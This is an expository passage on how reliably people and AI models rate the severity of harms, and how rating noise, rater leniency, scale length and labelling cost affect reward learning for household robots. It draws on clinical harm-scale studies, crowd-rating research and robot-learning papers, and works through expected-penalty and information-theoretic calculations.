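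The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has a harm scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* (Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues, 2013), nine clinicians trained to use the scale each rated the same 400 cases. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.51. With five levels and the version of kappa used in the study, this means that two clinicians chose the same level about 61% of the time.

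A larger test gave similar results. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes surveys sent to hospital safety managers, 921 for one version of the scale and 13,280 for its revision. The kappas were 0.51 and 0.47, respectively. In three of nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score. Revising the scale improved agreement in some scenarios and reduced it in others. More experienced raters reached a kappa of 0.58 with the revised version, which is still moderate agreement.

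Nurses have rated severity less consistently. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals graded nine incidents on a seven-level scale, and the kappa was only 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% chose moderate harm, 23% severe harm and 36% the top level, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found relatively poor agreement among nurses who graded error scenarios.

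Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a lack of education in assessing harm. This may be part of the explanation, but 99% of the nurses had received patient safety training, and 63% said it covered the criteria for grading incidents. The question itself may also have been ambiguous. A mislabelled specimen might cause no harm at all or lead to the wrong operation, so some nurses may have graded the likely outcome and others the worst possible one. *GuardianBench* avoids this ambiguity with separate questions about likelihood and severity.

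Kappa can make raters look less reliable than they are, because its basic form counts a disagreement between mild and moderate harm as heavily as one between mild harm and death. Anatchkova and colleagues found that most of the variation in ratings came from real differences between cases, and projected a reliability of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the average of more than two raters. The most likely explanation is that when clinicians disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring levels. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which collected five-point harm ratings of chatbot responses, also reports stronger agreement when the measure takes the order of the levels into account.

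How much a one-level rating error matters depends on the penalties for the two levels. Confusing mild with severe, for example, changes the penalty by a factor of 2 if the penalties are 5 and 10, but by a factor of 100 if they are 5 and 500.

### Same order, different numbers

Some raters use the scale differently but agree on which harms are worse. In *DisaBench* (2026), a collection of prompts for testing whether language models harm disabled people, the four annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Yet the annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The mock-jury studies found a similar pattern with punishment ratings and dollar awards.

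Leniency is one of several response styles, which are habits of using a scale that depend little on what is being rated. Some people mostly use the ends of the scale, while others stay near the middle. The participants who taught robots in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* chose different numbers of rating classes, so the paper warns against comparing their raw ratings.

In the button-pressing study, each worker's distribution of ratings differed significantly from that of 58% of the other workers on the good-or-bad scale and 84% on the long scale. All the workers watched the same clips, so the clips can't explain the differences. The test compared only these overall distributions, so it can detect that one rater is more generous than another, but it would miss a disagreement between two raters who gave the same number of high scores to different clips.

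The wording of the question can also change the ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), 79% of people who rated AI-generated images gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. About a quarter had an average difference of more than half a point. A robot's owner might therefore give different answers to "how bad was that for you?" and "how bad was that for your household?"

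### Do groups respond to severity differently?

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined whether higher scores from different demographic groups indicate more severe violations. Their main dataset contains AI-generated images that crowd workers scored from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained experts had labelled the same images safe or unsafe using guidelines. The workers belonged to 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Each group's score for an image was the most common score among its members.

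The first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether the experts consider a larger share of images unsafe at each higher score. Suppose they consider 10% of the images scored 0 to be unsafe, and 40%, 35%, 40% and 80% of those scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. The group's scores separate harmless images from very harmful ones, but a 2 or a 3 indicates no more danger than a 1. The measure increases when the percentage rises from one score to the next and decreases when it falls.

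The second measure, weighted recall area, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. It was between 62% and 66% for every ethnic group on sexual images, but only 50% to 55% on violent images.

Groups with Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest values on the first measure but did as well as other groups on the second. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that the experts considered unsafe did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. A learner could therefore rely more on broad distinctions in these ratings than on fine ones.

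These results depend on who defines severity. When Mishra and colleagues used the other crowd workers' judgement instead of the experts', the groups with Black raters had the lowest values on both measures. They suggest that the crowd may not perceive harm as historically marginalized groups do, so treating those groups' ratings as errors would be a mistake. They also warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

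A learner also gains little from knowing a rater's ethnic group. Agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within groups, where 1 would be perfect, and from 0.23 to 0.25 between each group and the others. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals in the same group.

### Are the middle levels less reliable?

Most of this evidence suggests that people rate less consistently in the middle of a scale than at its ends. The clinicians in Anatchkova and colleagues' study agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. Safety managers using the revised version of the same scale had difficulty telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. In Lee and colleagues' data, most nurses put surgery on the wrong part of the body at the top level, and two nurses chosen at random would give it the same grade about 56% of the time. They would agree 28% of the time about medication given at the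 wrong time, which nurses mostly rated as mild or no harm.

*PluriHarms* (2026) found the same on a much finer scale. A hundred people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful 150 prompts were, and they disagreed more about prompts written to be moderately to highly harmful than about those at the extremes.

This pattern has two ordinary causes. A rater can err in both directions from a middle level but in only one direction from an end. The ends are also often defined more clearly. For example, two clinicians can check whether a patient died, but telling mild harm from moderate harm depends on judgement.

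The top of a scale is less reliable when it has no clear definition. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Their ratings of one model, Pixtral 12B, showed notable disagreement at the most harmful end, which the paper attributes to inconsistent perceptions of severe harm. "Severe" damage in a home is probably closer to this case than to death in a hospital, so a designer shouldn't assume the most important label is the most reliable.

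### A setting for noise

The simplest way to allow for error is to tell the learner how noisy the ratings are, which RbRL does with the constant k. For example, if the class boundaries are 0.3 and 0.7, a clip with a rescaled return of 0.15 is in the middle of the severe class. The model gives a probability of about 0.5% that the rater will call this clip harmless if k = 10, and 17% if k = 2. A lower k therefore makes training react less strongly to a surprising label.

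A single noise level can't describe every rater or every kind of mistake. Wilde and colleagues used a fixed noise level for their sliders, but they suggest learning it for each user as the questions proceed, or replacing the normal distribution with a model that better describes people's errors.

Label smoothing is another general-purpose remedy. The learner gives most of the probability to the chosen label and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. Luu and colleagues tried this with three rating classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, which gave the chosen label 93.3% and each of the others 3.3%. It did not help a simulated robot arm learn to open a drawer, whereas changing the loss function did. Their labels came from an AI model, so this isn't direct evidence about people. But spreading the probability evenly doesn't fit severity errors well, because it assumes that raters confuse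 "severe" with "none" as often as with "mild".

### Fitting the scale to the rater

If raters differ mainly in leniency, a learner can use the threshold model with one shared score for each harm and separate thresholds for each rater. Suppose a strict rater has thresholds of 0 and 2 and a lenient rater has thresholds of 2 and 4. The strict rater is most likely to say "mild" when a harm's score is 1, and the lenient rater when it is 3. The strict rater would call a harm with a score of 3 severe 73% of the time. A rating of "mild" is therefore evidence of a worse harm when it comes from the lenient rater.

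The learner can fit these thresholds only if raters label some of the same clips. Otherwise it can't distinguish a lenient rater from one who happened to see milder harms. The model also assumes that everyone perceives the same underlying severity. Mishra and colleagues object that forcing raters onto a common scale makes real differences of opinion look like error. In *DisaBench*, for example, annotators gave their highest ratings to harms that matched their own experience of disability. Correcting for strictness might remove knowledge that the other annotators lacked.

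Yu and colleagues propose a correction, STEADY, that needs only one person's ratings. The algorithm sorts the ratings into a good group and a bad group by that person's own standards. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then adds each new rating to whichever group leaves the two further apart. A 6 out of 10 from a generous rater can therefore count as bad. The agent's reward is positive for the good group and negative for the bad group, multiplied by a weight based on where the rating falls among the others.

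The researchers trained a separate robot on each worker's ratings and ran each robot ten times. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14. With STEADY, the average return was 4.22 points higher than with good-or-bad ratings and 5.12 points higher than with uncorrected ratings from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 ratings therefore led to better results than good-or-bad ratings only after STEADY corrected them.

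STEADY corrects for how people use a rating scale, but it doesn't estimate how many times worse one harm is than another. Under the published formula, a rating's weight can't exceed 2, and it can't fall below 0.5 if the ratings in a group are spread symmetrically. The harshest rating then counts at most four times as much as the weakest bad one, no matter how serious the harm was.

### Asking again and showing examples

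Repeated ratings reduce random errors. Suppose each rater mistakes a severe harm for a mild one 20% of the time. If raters err independently, the majority will make this mistake 10.4% of the time with three raters and 5.8% with five. But adding raters won't help if they share a blind spot, such as not knowing that a vase is valuable, and asking a lenient rater again won't correct the leniency.

A majority vote also discards information. If one of three raters says "severe" and the other two say "mild", the majority label is "mild", just as it is when all three say "mild". The learner should be more cautious in the first case, so keeping all the votes is better.

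Anchor examples show raters what a given score means, which is meant to make their ratings more consistent. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four clips that the user has already scored. Two have predicted returns close to that of the new clip, and two show similar movements. Users can skip a difficult clip, or revise an earlier score if their standards have drifted. In a small trial, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing a button. The trial compared people with a simulated teacher, so it doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

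*PluriHarms* gave its raters an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100, but they still disagreed about cases in between. For severity labels, the most useful examples are probably harms near the boundary between mild and severe, where a designer most needs raters to agree.

### The expected penalty of a "mild" label

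Some errors will remain, and the agent can take them into account when it plans. Suppose 20% of harms are severe and the rest are mild. Raters call a severe harm "mild" 20% of the time and a mild harm "severe" 5% of the time. Out of 100 harms:

- Of the 20 severe harms, raters call 16 "severe" and 4 "mild".
- Of the 80 mild harms, they call 4 "severe" and 76 "mild".

Therefore, 80 harms are labeled "mild", but 4 of them (5%) are really severe. An agent that treats every label as correct will use the mild penalty for all 80. It could instead use the expected penalty. If the penalty is 5 for a mild harm and 10 for a severe one, the expected penalty is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25. If the severe penalty is 500, it is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 500 = 29.75.

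| Label | Chance that the harm is severe | Expected penalty (5 and 10) | Expected penalty (5 and 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 5.25 | 29.75 |
| Severe | 80% | 9 | 401 |

The same error rates thus raise the penalty for a "mild" label by 5% in one case and make it almost six times as large in the other. In general, the expected penalty for a "mild" label is m + q(s − m), where m and s are the mild and severe penalties and q is the chance that a harm labeled "mild" is actually severe.

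Errors also limit how differently the agent should treat the two labels. With correct labels and penalties of 5 and 500, it would cause up to 99 mild harms to avoid a severe one. With these noisy labels, it should accept no more than 13 harms labelled "mild" to avoid one labelled "severe", because 14 would have an expected penalty of 416.5, which is more than that of the "severe" one. Even if a severe harm were a million times as bad as a mild one, the expected penalty for a "severe" label would be less than 16 times that for a "mild" label, because a harm labelled "severe" is only 16 times as likely to be severe (80% compared with 5%).

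To use this method, a designer must estimate the raters' error rates, for example by having a careful panel check a sample of labels. A rough estimate is enough when the severity ratio is low. If raters miss between 10% and 30% of severe harms, and the penalties are 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm, the expected penalty for a "mild" label is between 5.13 and 5.37. If the penalty for severe harm is 500 instead, the expected penalty is between 17.7 and 41.2.

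The result also depends on how common severe harms are. If they fall from 20% to 2% of all harms as the robot improves, only 0.4% of "mild" labels are given to severe harms, and the expected penalty with the higher ratio falls from 29.75 to about 7. But three-quarters of "severe" labels are then wrong. An agent that keeps using the old probabilities will be too cautious.

A classifier trained on noisy labels needs a similar correction, because it predicts the raters' labels rather than the true severity. Suppose it predicts that raters would call 10% of the harms in a certain kind of situation "severe". If raters give that label to 5% of mild harms and 80% of severe ones, the true share of severe harms is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 7%.

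To see what noise costs, suppose a rater has labelled the harm on the direct route "mild", and the agent can avoid it by taking eight extra steps at a cost of 1 each. The average costs are:

| How the agent decides | Penalties 5 and 10 | Penalties 5 and 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the label | 5.25 | 29.75 |
| Uses the expected penalty | 5.25 | 8 |
| Knows the true severity | 5.15 | 5.15 |

With a severity ratio of 2, the agent loses only 0.10 on average to noise, so a second opinion would hardly be worth asking for. With a ratio of 100, it loses 24.60 if it treats the label as correct. If it uses the expected penalty instead, it always takes the detour, usually to avoid a mild harm, and loses only 2.85. As the severe penalty rises, the loss from treating the label as correct grows in proportion, while the loss from using the expected penalty never exceeds 2.85, as long as a harmless detour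 of that length exists.

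## How many levels are worth asking for?

A severity scale can have three levels, such as "none", "mild" and "severe", add others such as "moderate" or "catastrophic", or use numbers from 1 to 10. Researchers have measured some of the benefits and drawbacks of extra levels, but mostly with simulated raters, walking robots or people rating films. Only one comparison, between plain approval and approval with severity labels, concerns side effects, so most of the conclusions here about severity are inferences.

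### From two classes to eight

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White and colleagues varied the number of rating classes in two simulated walking tasks, with ten runs per setting. A program supplied 1,000 ratings for a two-legged robot and 2,000 for a four-legged one. With the two-legged robot, RbRL improved as classes were added and beat preference-based learning with five or six. With the four-legged robot, RbRL beat preference-based learning with two or three classes but got worse as more were added.

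The simulated rater made no mistakes, so rating errors cannot explain the decline. The six-class labels also contained all the information in the coarser ones, because merging six evenly spaced classes in pairs gives the three-class scale, and merging them in threes gives the two-class scale. The decline must therefore come from how RbRL learns from finer labels, or from chance.

White and colleagues suspect that more classes helped the two-legged robot because of the thresholds, which divided the widest possible range of returns evenly. Suppose that range runs from 0 to 60. With two classes, the only threshold is 30, so an untrained robot that never gets above 20 is always rated "bad", and the algorithm learns nothing from its ratings. With six classes, the lowest threshold is 10, and the ratings separate the robot's worst attempts from its slightly better ones. If they are right, a two-class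 scale with a lower threshold might have worked as well. Using six classes can also leave some of them almost empty, which RbRL handles badly.

One of the researchers then rated clips of the simulated cheetah using every number of classes from two to eight, with three runs for each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that a rater can attach a physical meaning to each of a few levels but not to each of many. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The only rater worked on the study, and three runs per setting can't reliably show that seven classes are better than eight. Their study with 20 non-experts used only two classes, so it can't show how the number of classes affects the results.

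Kharyal and colleagues ran a similar test in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, using simulated ratings of a robot arm that reaches for a target. RbRL's results depended heavily on the number of levels, while those of R4, which learns from the order of the ratings, hardly changed. A designer using R4 therefore has less need to search for the right number, but extra levels also gained R4 almost nothing in this task.

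This may be because each added level puts fewer new pairs of clips in order. R4 learns only how clips should rank against each other, and 100 clips form 4,950 pairs. If the levels are equally common, two levels order 2,500 of those pairs, three order 3,333, six order 4,166 and eight order 4,374. The third level therefore adds 833 pairs, while the seventh and eighth together add only 208.

The placement of the levels also matters. In R4's online tests, the simulated rater used finer levels for the first 40 ratings, when most behaviour was poor, and merged some of them later. For one walking task, it started with 16 levels, eight of them in the bottom tenth of the scale, and ended with ten, three of them in the bottom tenth. A designer could similarly put more severity levels where a robot's harms currently fall. The researchers did not test the changing levels separately, so their contribution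 to R4's results is unknown.

### Levels narrower than the rater's error

RbRL's formula gives another reason why extra levels may add little. If mᵢ is the midpoint of class i and w is its width, then

−k(r − Bᵢ)(r − Bᵢ₊₁) = −k(r − mᵢ)² + kw²/4

When all classes have the same width, the last term cancels, and the probability of class i is proportional to exp(−k(r − mᵢ)²). This has the shape of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(2k). Choosing k therefore amounts to assuming a rater's typical error, as a share of the whole scale. That error is about 0.22 for k = 10 and 0.13 for k = 30.

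Three equal classes each cover 0.33 of the scale, which is wider than either error. Six classes each cover 0.17, which is narrower than the error for k = 10. With k = 10, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.60 for a clip in the middle of the second of three classes, but only 0.31 for a clip in the middle of the third of six. The algorithm therefore treats neighbouring levels as easy to confuse and learns less from the difference between them.

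This is reasonable if the rater is that imprecise. In Yu and colleagues' study, online workers rated robot clips from 0 to 10 and gave the same clip the same score only a quarter of the time, so many of the 11 levels were evidently narrower than the workers' errors. But if a rater can use six levels accurately, keeping k at 10 wastes some of that accuracy.

### What more options do for reliability

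Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, summarise two of the main results from psychology on how many answers a question should offer. Churchill and Peter's 1984 review of 108 publications found that reliability generally rises with the number of options. Preston and Colman's 2000 study compared scales of 2 to 101 points and found that people were happiest and most consistent with 5 to 10, though they said the 101-point scale was best for expressing their feelings.

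This can be true even though Yu and colleagues' workers rarely repeated their exact scores, because reliability usually means that answers stay in roughly the same order, not that they stay identical. Someone who rates three harms 2, 5 and 9 and later rates them 3, 6 and 9 has changed two answers but kept the order. The second set is almost as good as the first for a learner that uses the order or approximate position of ratings, but two of its three labels are wrong for a learner that treats each level as a separate category.

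More options don't always produce a better average either. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, found in simulations that more choices usually reduced error, but that fewer choices gave a smaller error surprisingly often. Rounding errors can cancel on a coarse scale and add up on a finer one. Suppose the true scores are 20 and 70 out of 100, which average 45. Rounding each to 0 or 100 gives an average of 50, but rounding each to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 gives an average of 25.

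Information theory allows a fairer comparison between scales of different lengths. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) measured how many bits a film rating contains about the viewer's opinion of the film. Nobody can observe that opinion directly, so they used pairs of ratings that one person gave the same film at different times. The mutual information between the two ratings is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the person's opinion stays the same and each rating depends only on that opinion plus independent error, the mutual information can't exceed the information that a rating contains about the opinion. If people remember and repeat their first answer, the method overestimates the information.

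Using data from an earlier study, Kluver and colleagues obtained 0.423 bits per rating for a 2-point scale, 0.825 for a 6-point scale and 0.813 for a 10-point scale. Going from two levels to six almost doubled the information, but going from six to ten added nothing. A 10-point rating could in principle carry 3.32 bits, but these ratings carried less than the 1 bit in an error-free answer to a balanced yes-or-no question.

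Robot clips may be harder to rate than films. When workers in Yu and colleagues' study rated the same clips good or bad twice, their two answers matched 76.3% of the time. If both answers were equally common and people were equally likely to change either one, the mutual information between the two ratings was about 0.21 bits, half the figure for films. A designer might gain more by making the existing levels clearer than by adding new ones.

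### Seconds per rating

Sparling and Sen measured how long people take to rate items on coarser and finer scales. In an online survey, 348 people gave 12,847 ratings of films and the helpfulness of product reviews, using a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars, or a 100-point slider. The times below are averages per item shown, and the last column gives satisfaction with each scale, from 1 to 5.

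| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 3.12 | 13.59 | 2.78 |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.91 | 15.47 | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 4.17 |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 2.56 |

Finer scales took longer to use, but rating with five stars took only 5% longer than with thumbs for films and 6% longer for reviews. Across both kinds of item, the difference between thumbs and stars was not statistically significant. People also liked the stars best, so they apparently didn't find the three extra levels a burden. The slider was slower and the least popular.

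These times slightly understate how much longer finer scales take per rating, because people skipped more items when they had more options. They rated 73.9% of items with thumbs, 69.5% with stars and 67.9% with the slider. Dividing the overall time by the share of items rated gives roughly 13.4 seconds per rating for thumbs and 14.5 for stars, a difference of 8%. People may skip the items they are least sure about. That isn't necessarily bad, but when they are rating harms, it leaves the learner without labels near the boundary between mild and severe.

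To measure mental effort, the researchers also timed how long people took to notice and click a button that slowly turned red. People who are thinking hard should respond later. Responses were fastest with the "like" button, at 5.47 seconds. Averages for the other three scales ranged from 5.89 to 6.13 seconds and did not differ significantly. The measure was noisy, so this is weak evidence that two and five levels require equal effort.

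The difference between films and reviews is relevant to rating robots. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall or experience an item and then choose a rating, and that the scale mainly affects the second step. Reading a long review takes up most of the rater's time, so a finer scale adds proportionally little. Likewise, a few extra seconds to grade the damage hardly matter after watching a minute of a robot's behaviour, though they matter more for clips of one or two seconds.

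Ratings in the middle of a scale took longest. A three-star review took about 2.5 seconds longer to rate than a one-star review, after adjusting for length. A household robot that rarely does harm would mostly receive "none", which is probably quick to choose because it is at the end of the scale. The slower decisions between mild and severe would be rare.

The closest evidence from robotics also suggests that finer scales add little work for raters, since Yu and colleagues' two groups took almost the same time with good-or-bad ratings and ratings from 0 to 10. The workload results from RbRL and R4 don't help here, because neither study compared coarse scales with fine ones.

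Kluver and colleagues divided the bits of information in each rating by the seconds it took to give. Using times from Sparling and Sen's study, they estimated 0.108 bits per second for a 2-point scale and 0.188 for a 10-point scale, so the finer scale yielded 74% more information in the same time. These estimates combine data from different participants in different experiments. Kluver and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had yet run the direct test, in which people would rate the same items twice, using a different scale each time.

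### When does a third level repay its time?

A similar calculation shows how much extra time a severity label is worth. If level i has probability pᵢ and the rater makes no mistakes, the information in one rating is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A rating with two equally common levels carries 1 bit of information, and one with three carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If information per second is all that matters, a three-level rating is worth asking for if it takes up to 58% longer than a two-level one. Participants in White and colleagues' study gave about 14 two-level ratings a minute, or one every 4.3 seconds, so a three-level rating could take up to 2.5 seconds longer. The gain shrinks as the scale grows, since going from three equally common levels to four adds 26% to the information in each rating, and going from nine to ten adds only 5%.

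Severe harms are usually much rarer than this. If 90% of clips show no harm, 8% a mild harm and 2% a severe one, a three-level rating carries 0.54 bits, while an answer of "harm" or "no harm" carries 0.47 bits. The severity label therefore adds only 15% more information, which is worth about 0.7 seconds of the rater's time.

The gain is small because the severity label adds information only when there is a harm to grade, which happens in 10% of clips. Of those harms, 20% are severe, so learning whether a harm is severe provides 0.72 bits. The average gain per clip is 0.1 × 0.72, or about 0.07 bits.

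Rating errors reduce the gain further. Suppose raters always notice a harm but call 20% of severe harms mild and 5% of mild harms severe. A severity label then contains 0.35 bits about the true severity, and the average gain per clip falls to 0.035 bits. The label adds about 7% to the information in the yes-or-no answer and is worth only 0.3 seconds of rating time. By this measure, the third level would barely justify the extra time, since five stars took 5% to 8% longer than thumbs.

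### Why bits are not value

Counting bits gives every distinction equal weight, even those that never affect what the robot does. In the earlier room with two vases, the path that causes severe harm is two steps shorter than the path that causes mild harm. Each extra step carries a penalty of 1, and an agent whose only feedback is "no" gives both vases the severe penalty. The totals below add the true penalty for the harm to the penalty for any steps beyond the shortest route.

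| Harmless route | Mild and severe penalties | Cost without severity labels | Cost with severity labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| None | 5 and 50 | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 steps longer | 5 and 50 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 steps longer | 5 and 50 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The rater gives the same two labels in every row, and they contain the same number of bits. The labels save 43 per trip when there is no harmless route and the severe penalty is 50, but nothing when a short detour avoids both vases.

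The rarest labels can therefore be the most valuable. Suppose one severe harm in 20 is a catastrophe, such as a fire, so that catastrophes occur in 0.1% of clips. A fourth level for them adds 0.006 bits per clip, an increase of about 1%. Judged by information per second, that level would be worth less than a twentieth of a second of extra rating time per clip. But without it, an agent that must choose between a likely fire and a broken heirloom can't tell from the labels that the fire is worse.

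If 100 clips include 90 with no harm, 8 with mild harm and 2 with severe harm, a yes-or-no rating of harm puts 900 pairs of clips in order. Separating mild from severe harm adds only 16 more. Those 16 pairs may have little effect on training if the method weights all pairs equally, even though they are the only direct evidence about which harms are worse.

A better way to judge an extra level is to consider whether it could change a decision, how often that decision will arise, and how much harm the better choice would prevent. A designer can estimate this before asking anyone for ratings, by planning with several plausible penalties for each type of harm. If the robot takes the same route whichever penalties are used, the severity label isn't worth asking for. A careful answer may be worth several minutes when the route depends on whether a harm is mild or severe.

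### Grading only the harms

A designer can avoid most of the extra rating effort by first asking whether the behaviour was acceptable, then asking how bad it was only if the rater says no. Together, the two answers contain the same information as a three-level rating.

If 10% of clips show harm and the second question takes two seconds, it adds an average of 0.2 seconds per clip. With the error rates above, the severity label was worth 0.3 seconds per clip, so the question is now worth asking even if we count only the bits of information gained. That would remain true if the question took up to just over three seconds, or over six seconds if raters made no mistakes.

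The designer could use the time saved to ask more detailed questions about each of those few harms. A rater could choose among five severity levels, compare the damage with a reference harm, or say how many mild harms would be as bad. Asking these questions about every clip would be tedious, and most answers would be that nothing happened.

This design has two likely weaknesses. Raters may learn that "acceptable" ends the questions sooner and start to approve minor harms, especially when tired. If a rater overlooks a severe harm when answering the first question, the second question never appears. A designer can check for both by occasionally asking the full question after an approval, or by showing some approved clips to another rater.

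### Choosing the question by its cost

The annotated approval that Anand and Saisubramanian tested has this two-part form, since the person labels only the actions they disapprove of. Their agent also chooses between this and other feedback formats as it learns. Each format f has a cost C(f), which stands for the person's time or mental effort, and a probability ψ(f) that the person will answer. The agent picks the format with the highest score:

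score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here V_f is what the paper calls the format's information gain, t is the current round number, n_f is the number of times the person has answered in that format, and ε is a small constant. The second term makes the agent more likely to try formats it has seldom used.

The printed formula divides by the information gain, although the paper describes the method as choosing the format that maximises this gain. Suppose approval has an answer probability of 0.9, a cost of 1 and a gain of 0.1, while annotated approval has a probability of 0.8, a cost of 2 and a gain of 0.3. The first term is then 9 for approval and 1.3 for annotated approval, so the formula favours the less informative format. Multiplying by the gain instead gives 0.09 for approval and 0.12 for annotated approval, which favours the more informative format.

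This could be a misprint, but the definition of V_f doesn't settle whether the rule should multiply or divide by it. V_f is the divergence between the person's feedback and the agent's predictions after the agent has trained on that feedback. A high value means that the predictions still differ from the feedback, which isn't the same as the agent having learned a lot. Dividing by V_f would therefore favour formats that the classifier learns to reproduce well, while multiplying would favour those it reproduces poorly. Neither matches the usual meaning of information gain. The published algorithm also sets V_f to 0 at the start, so dividing by it would leave the first term undefined at first. The right choice depends on what V_f is meant to measure, which anyone using the rule would need to decide first.

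A designer could instead measure how much each format improves the agent's predictions of unseen feedback per second of the person's time. Missing a severe harm should count for more than missing a mild one. The time assigned to each format should also vary with the situation, since an obvious harm takes less time to grade than a borderline one. By contrast, Anand and Saisubramanian assume a fixed cost and answer probability for each format.

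In their simulations, the only direct comparison of two and three levels for side effects, approval performed about equally well with and without severity labels. But in the workshop version of the study, the classifier trained on annotated approval failed to identify mild harms. If the main study had the same problem, the agent received severity labels but did not learn to use them. Adding severity labels to corrections did improve predictions in the vase room. A finer scale can be useless with a poor learner or too few examples, so the approval result doesn't show that severity is unimportant or that asking for a third level is wasted effort.

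### Letting a model do the rating

If an AI model gives the ratings, a person's time is no longer the main limit. Luu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro for each simulated robot-arm task. At 14 ratings a minute, a person would need about 12 hours to give that many. Gemini described what it saw, then chose a rating based on that description.

Even so, more levels were not always better. The researchers compared two, three and four levels in two tasks, with three runs for each. Two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, three worked best for opening a drawer, and four did worse in both. They point out that a puck is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open. This suggests that the levels should match differences a rater can see. For household damage, "nothing broken", "broken but repairable" and "beyond repair" may work better than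 five unexplained numbers.

The learning algorithm may also have contributed to the poor results with four levels. The version of the RbRL formula in their paper omits k, which is equivalent to setting k to 1 and assuming an error of about 0.7 of the whole scale. With four equal classes, a clip in the middle of the second class would then have a 27% probability of being labeled correctly, barely above the 25% expected by chance. If the code uses the same formula, the algorithm could hardly distinguish four levels even with perfect ratings.

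Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the same successful attempts ten times and compared its ratings with whether the task was complete at each moment. Its ratings were right 90% of the time for the puck, 65% for the drawer and 66.8% for kicking a ball into a goal, not counting "average" ratings where the scale had three levels. Identical images sometimes received different ratings, even with the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's answers. Gemini sometimes called a fully open drawer "bad" on the two-level scale, and "bad" or "very bad" on the four-level scale.

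The accuracy varied by only about four percentage points between repetitions, which the researchers take as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor. But an average over many images stays steady even if the individual ratings are random. Someone who tossed a coin for every image would get close to 50% each time. A designer needs to know whether the model gets the same images wrong in each repetition, because repeating the question corrects only independent mistakes.

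The information in a rating depends heavily on its accuracy. If success and failure are equally common and the model errs equally often on both, a rating that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, while one that is right 65% of the time carries 0.07 bits. A designer would need about eight of the less accurate ratings to match one of the more accurate ones, and only if their errors were independent.

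These accuracies are for a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better. The setup would still need to change before a model could rate side effects. Luu and colleagues told Gemini to focus on the object the robot had to move, and in the simulated arm tasks they removed the robot from the images to make the analysis easier. Gemini based each rating on a single image. A model with those instructions could rate a drawer "good" while ignoring a vase the arm had knocked over on the way. To rate severity, it would need images from before and after the action, a view of the surroundings, and a question about damage.

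Luu and colleagues recommend checking a model's consistency before choosing the number of levels. A designer could have the model rate a few clips repeatedly with two, three and four levels, and include some harms whose severity people already agree on. This takes little effort compared with training a robot on thousands of bad labels.

A model and a person could also share the work. Suppose a model screens 10,000 clips, of which 9,000 are harmless, 800 show mild harm and 200 show severe harm. If it flags 90% of the harmful clips and 10% of the harmless ones, a person has to grade 1,800 clips, which takes about two hours instead of 12. But if the model misses mild and severe harms at the same rate, it misses 20 severe ones. The person could check a random sample of the 8,200 unflagged clips, but a sample of 500 would have about a 30% chance of containing none of those 20.
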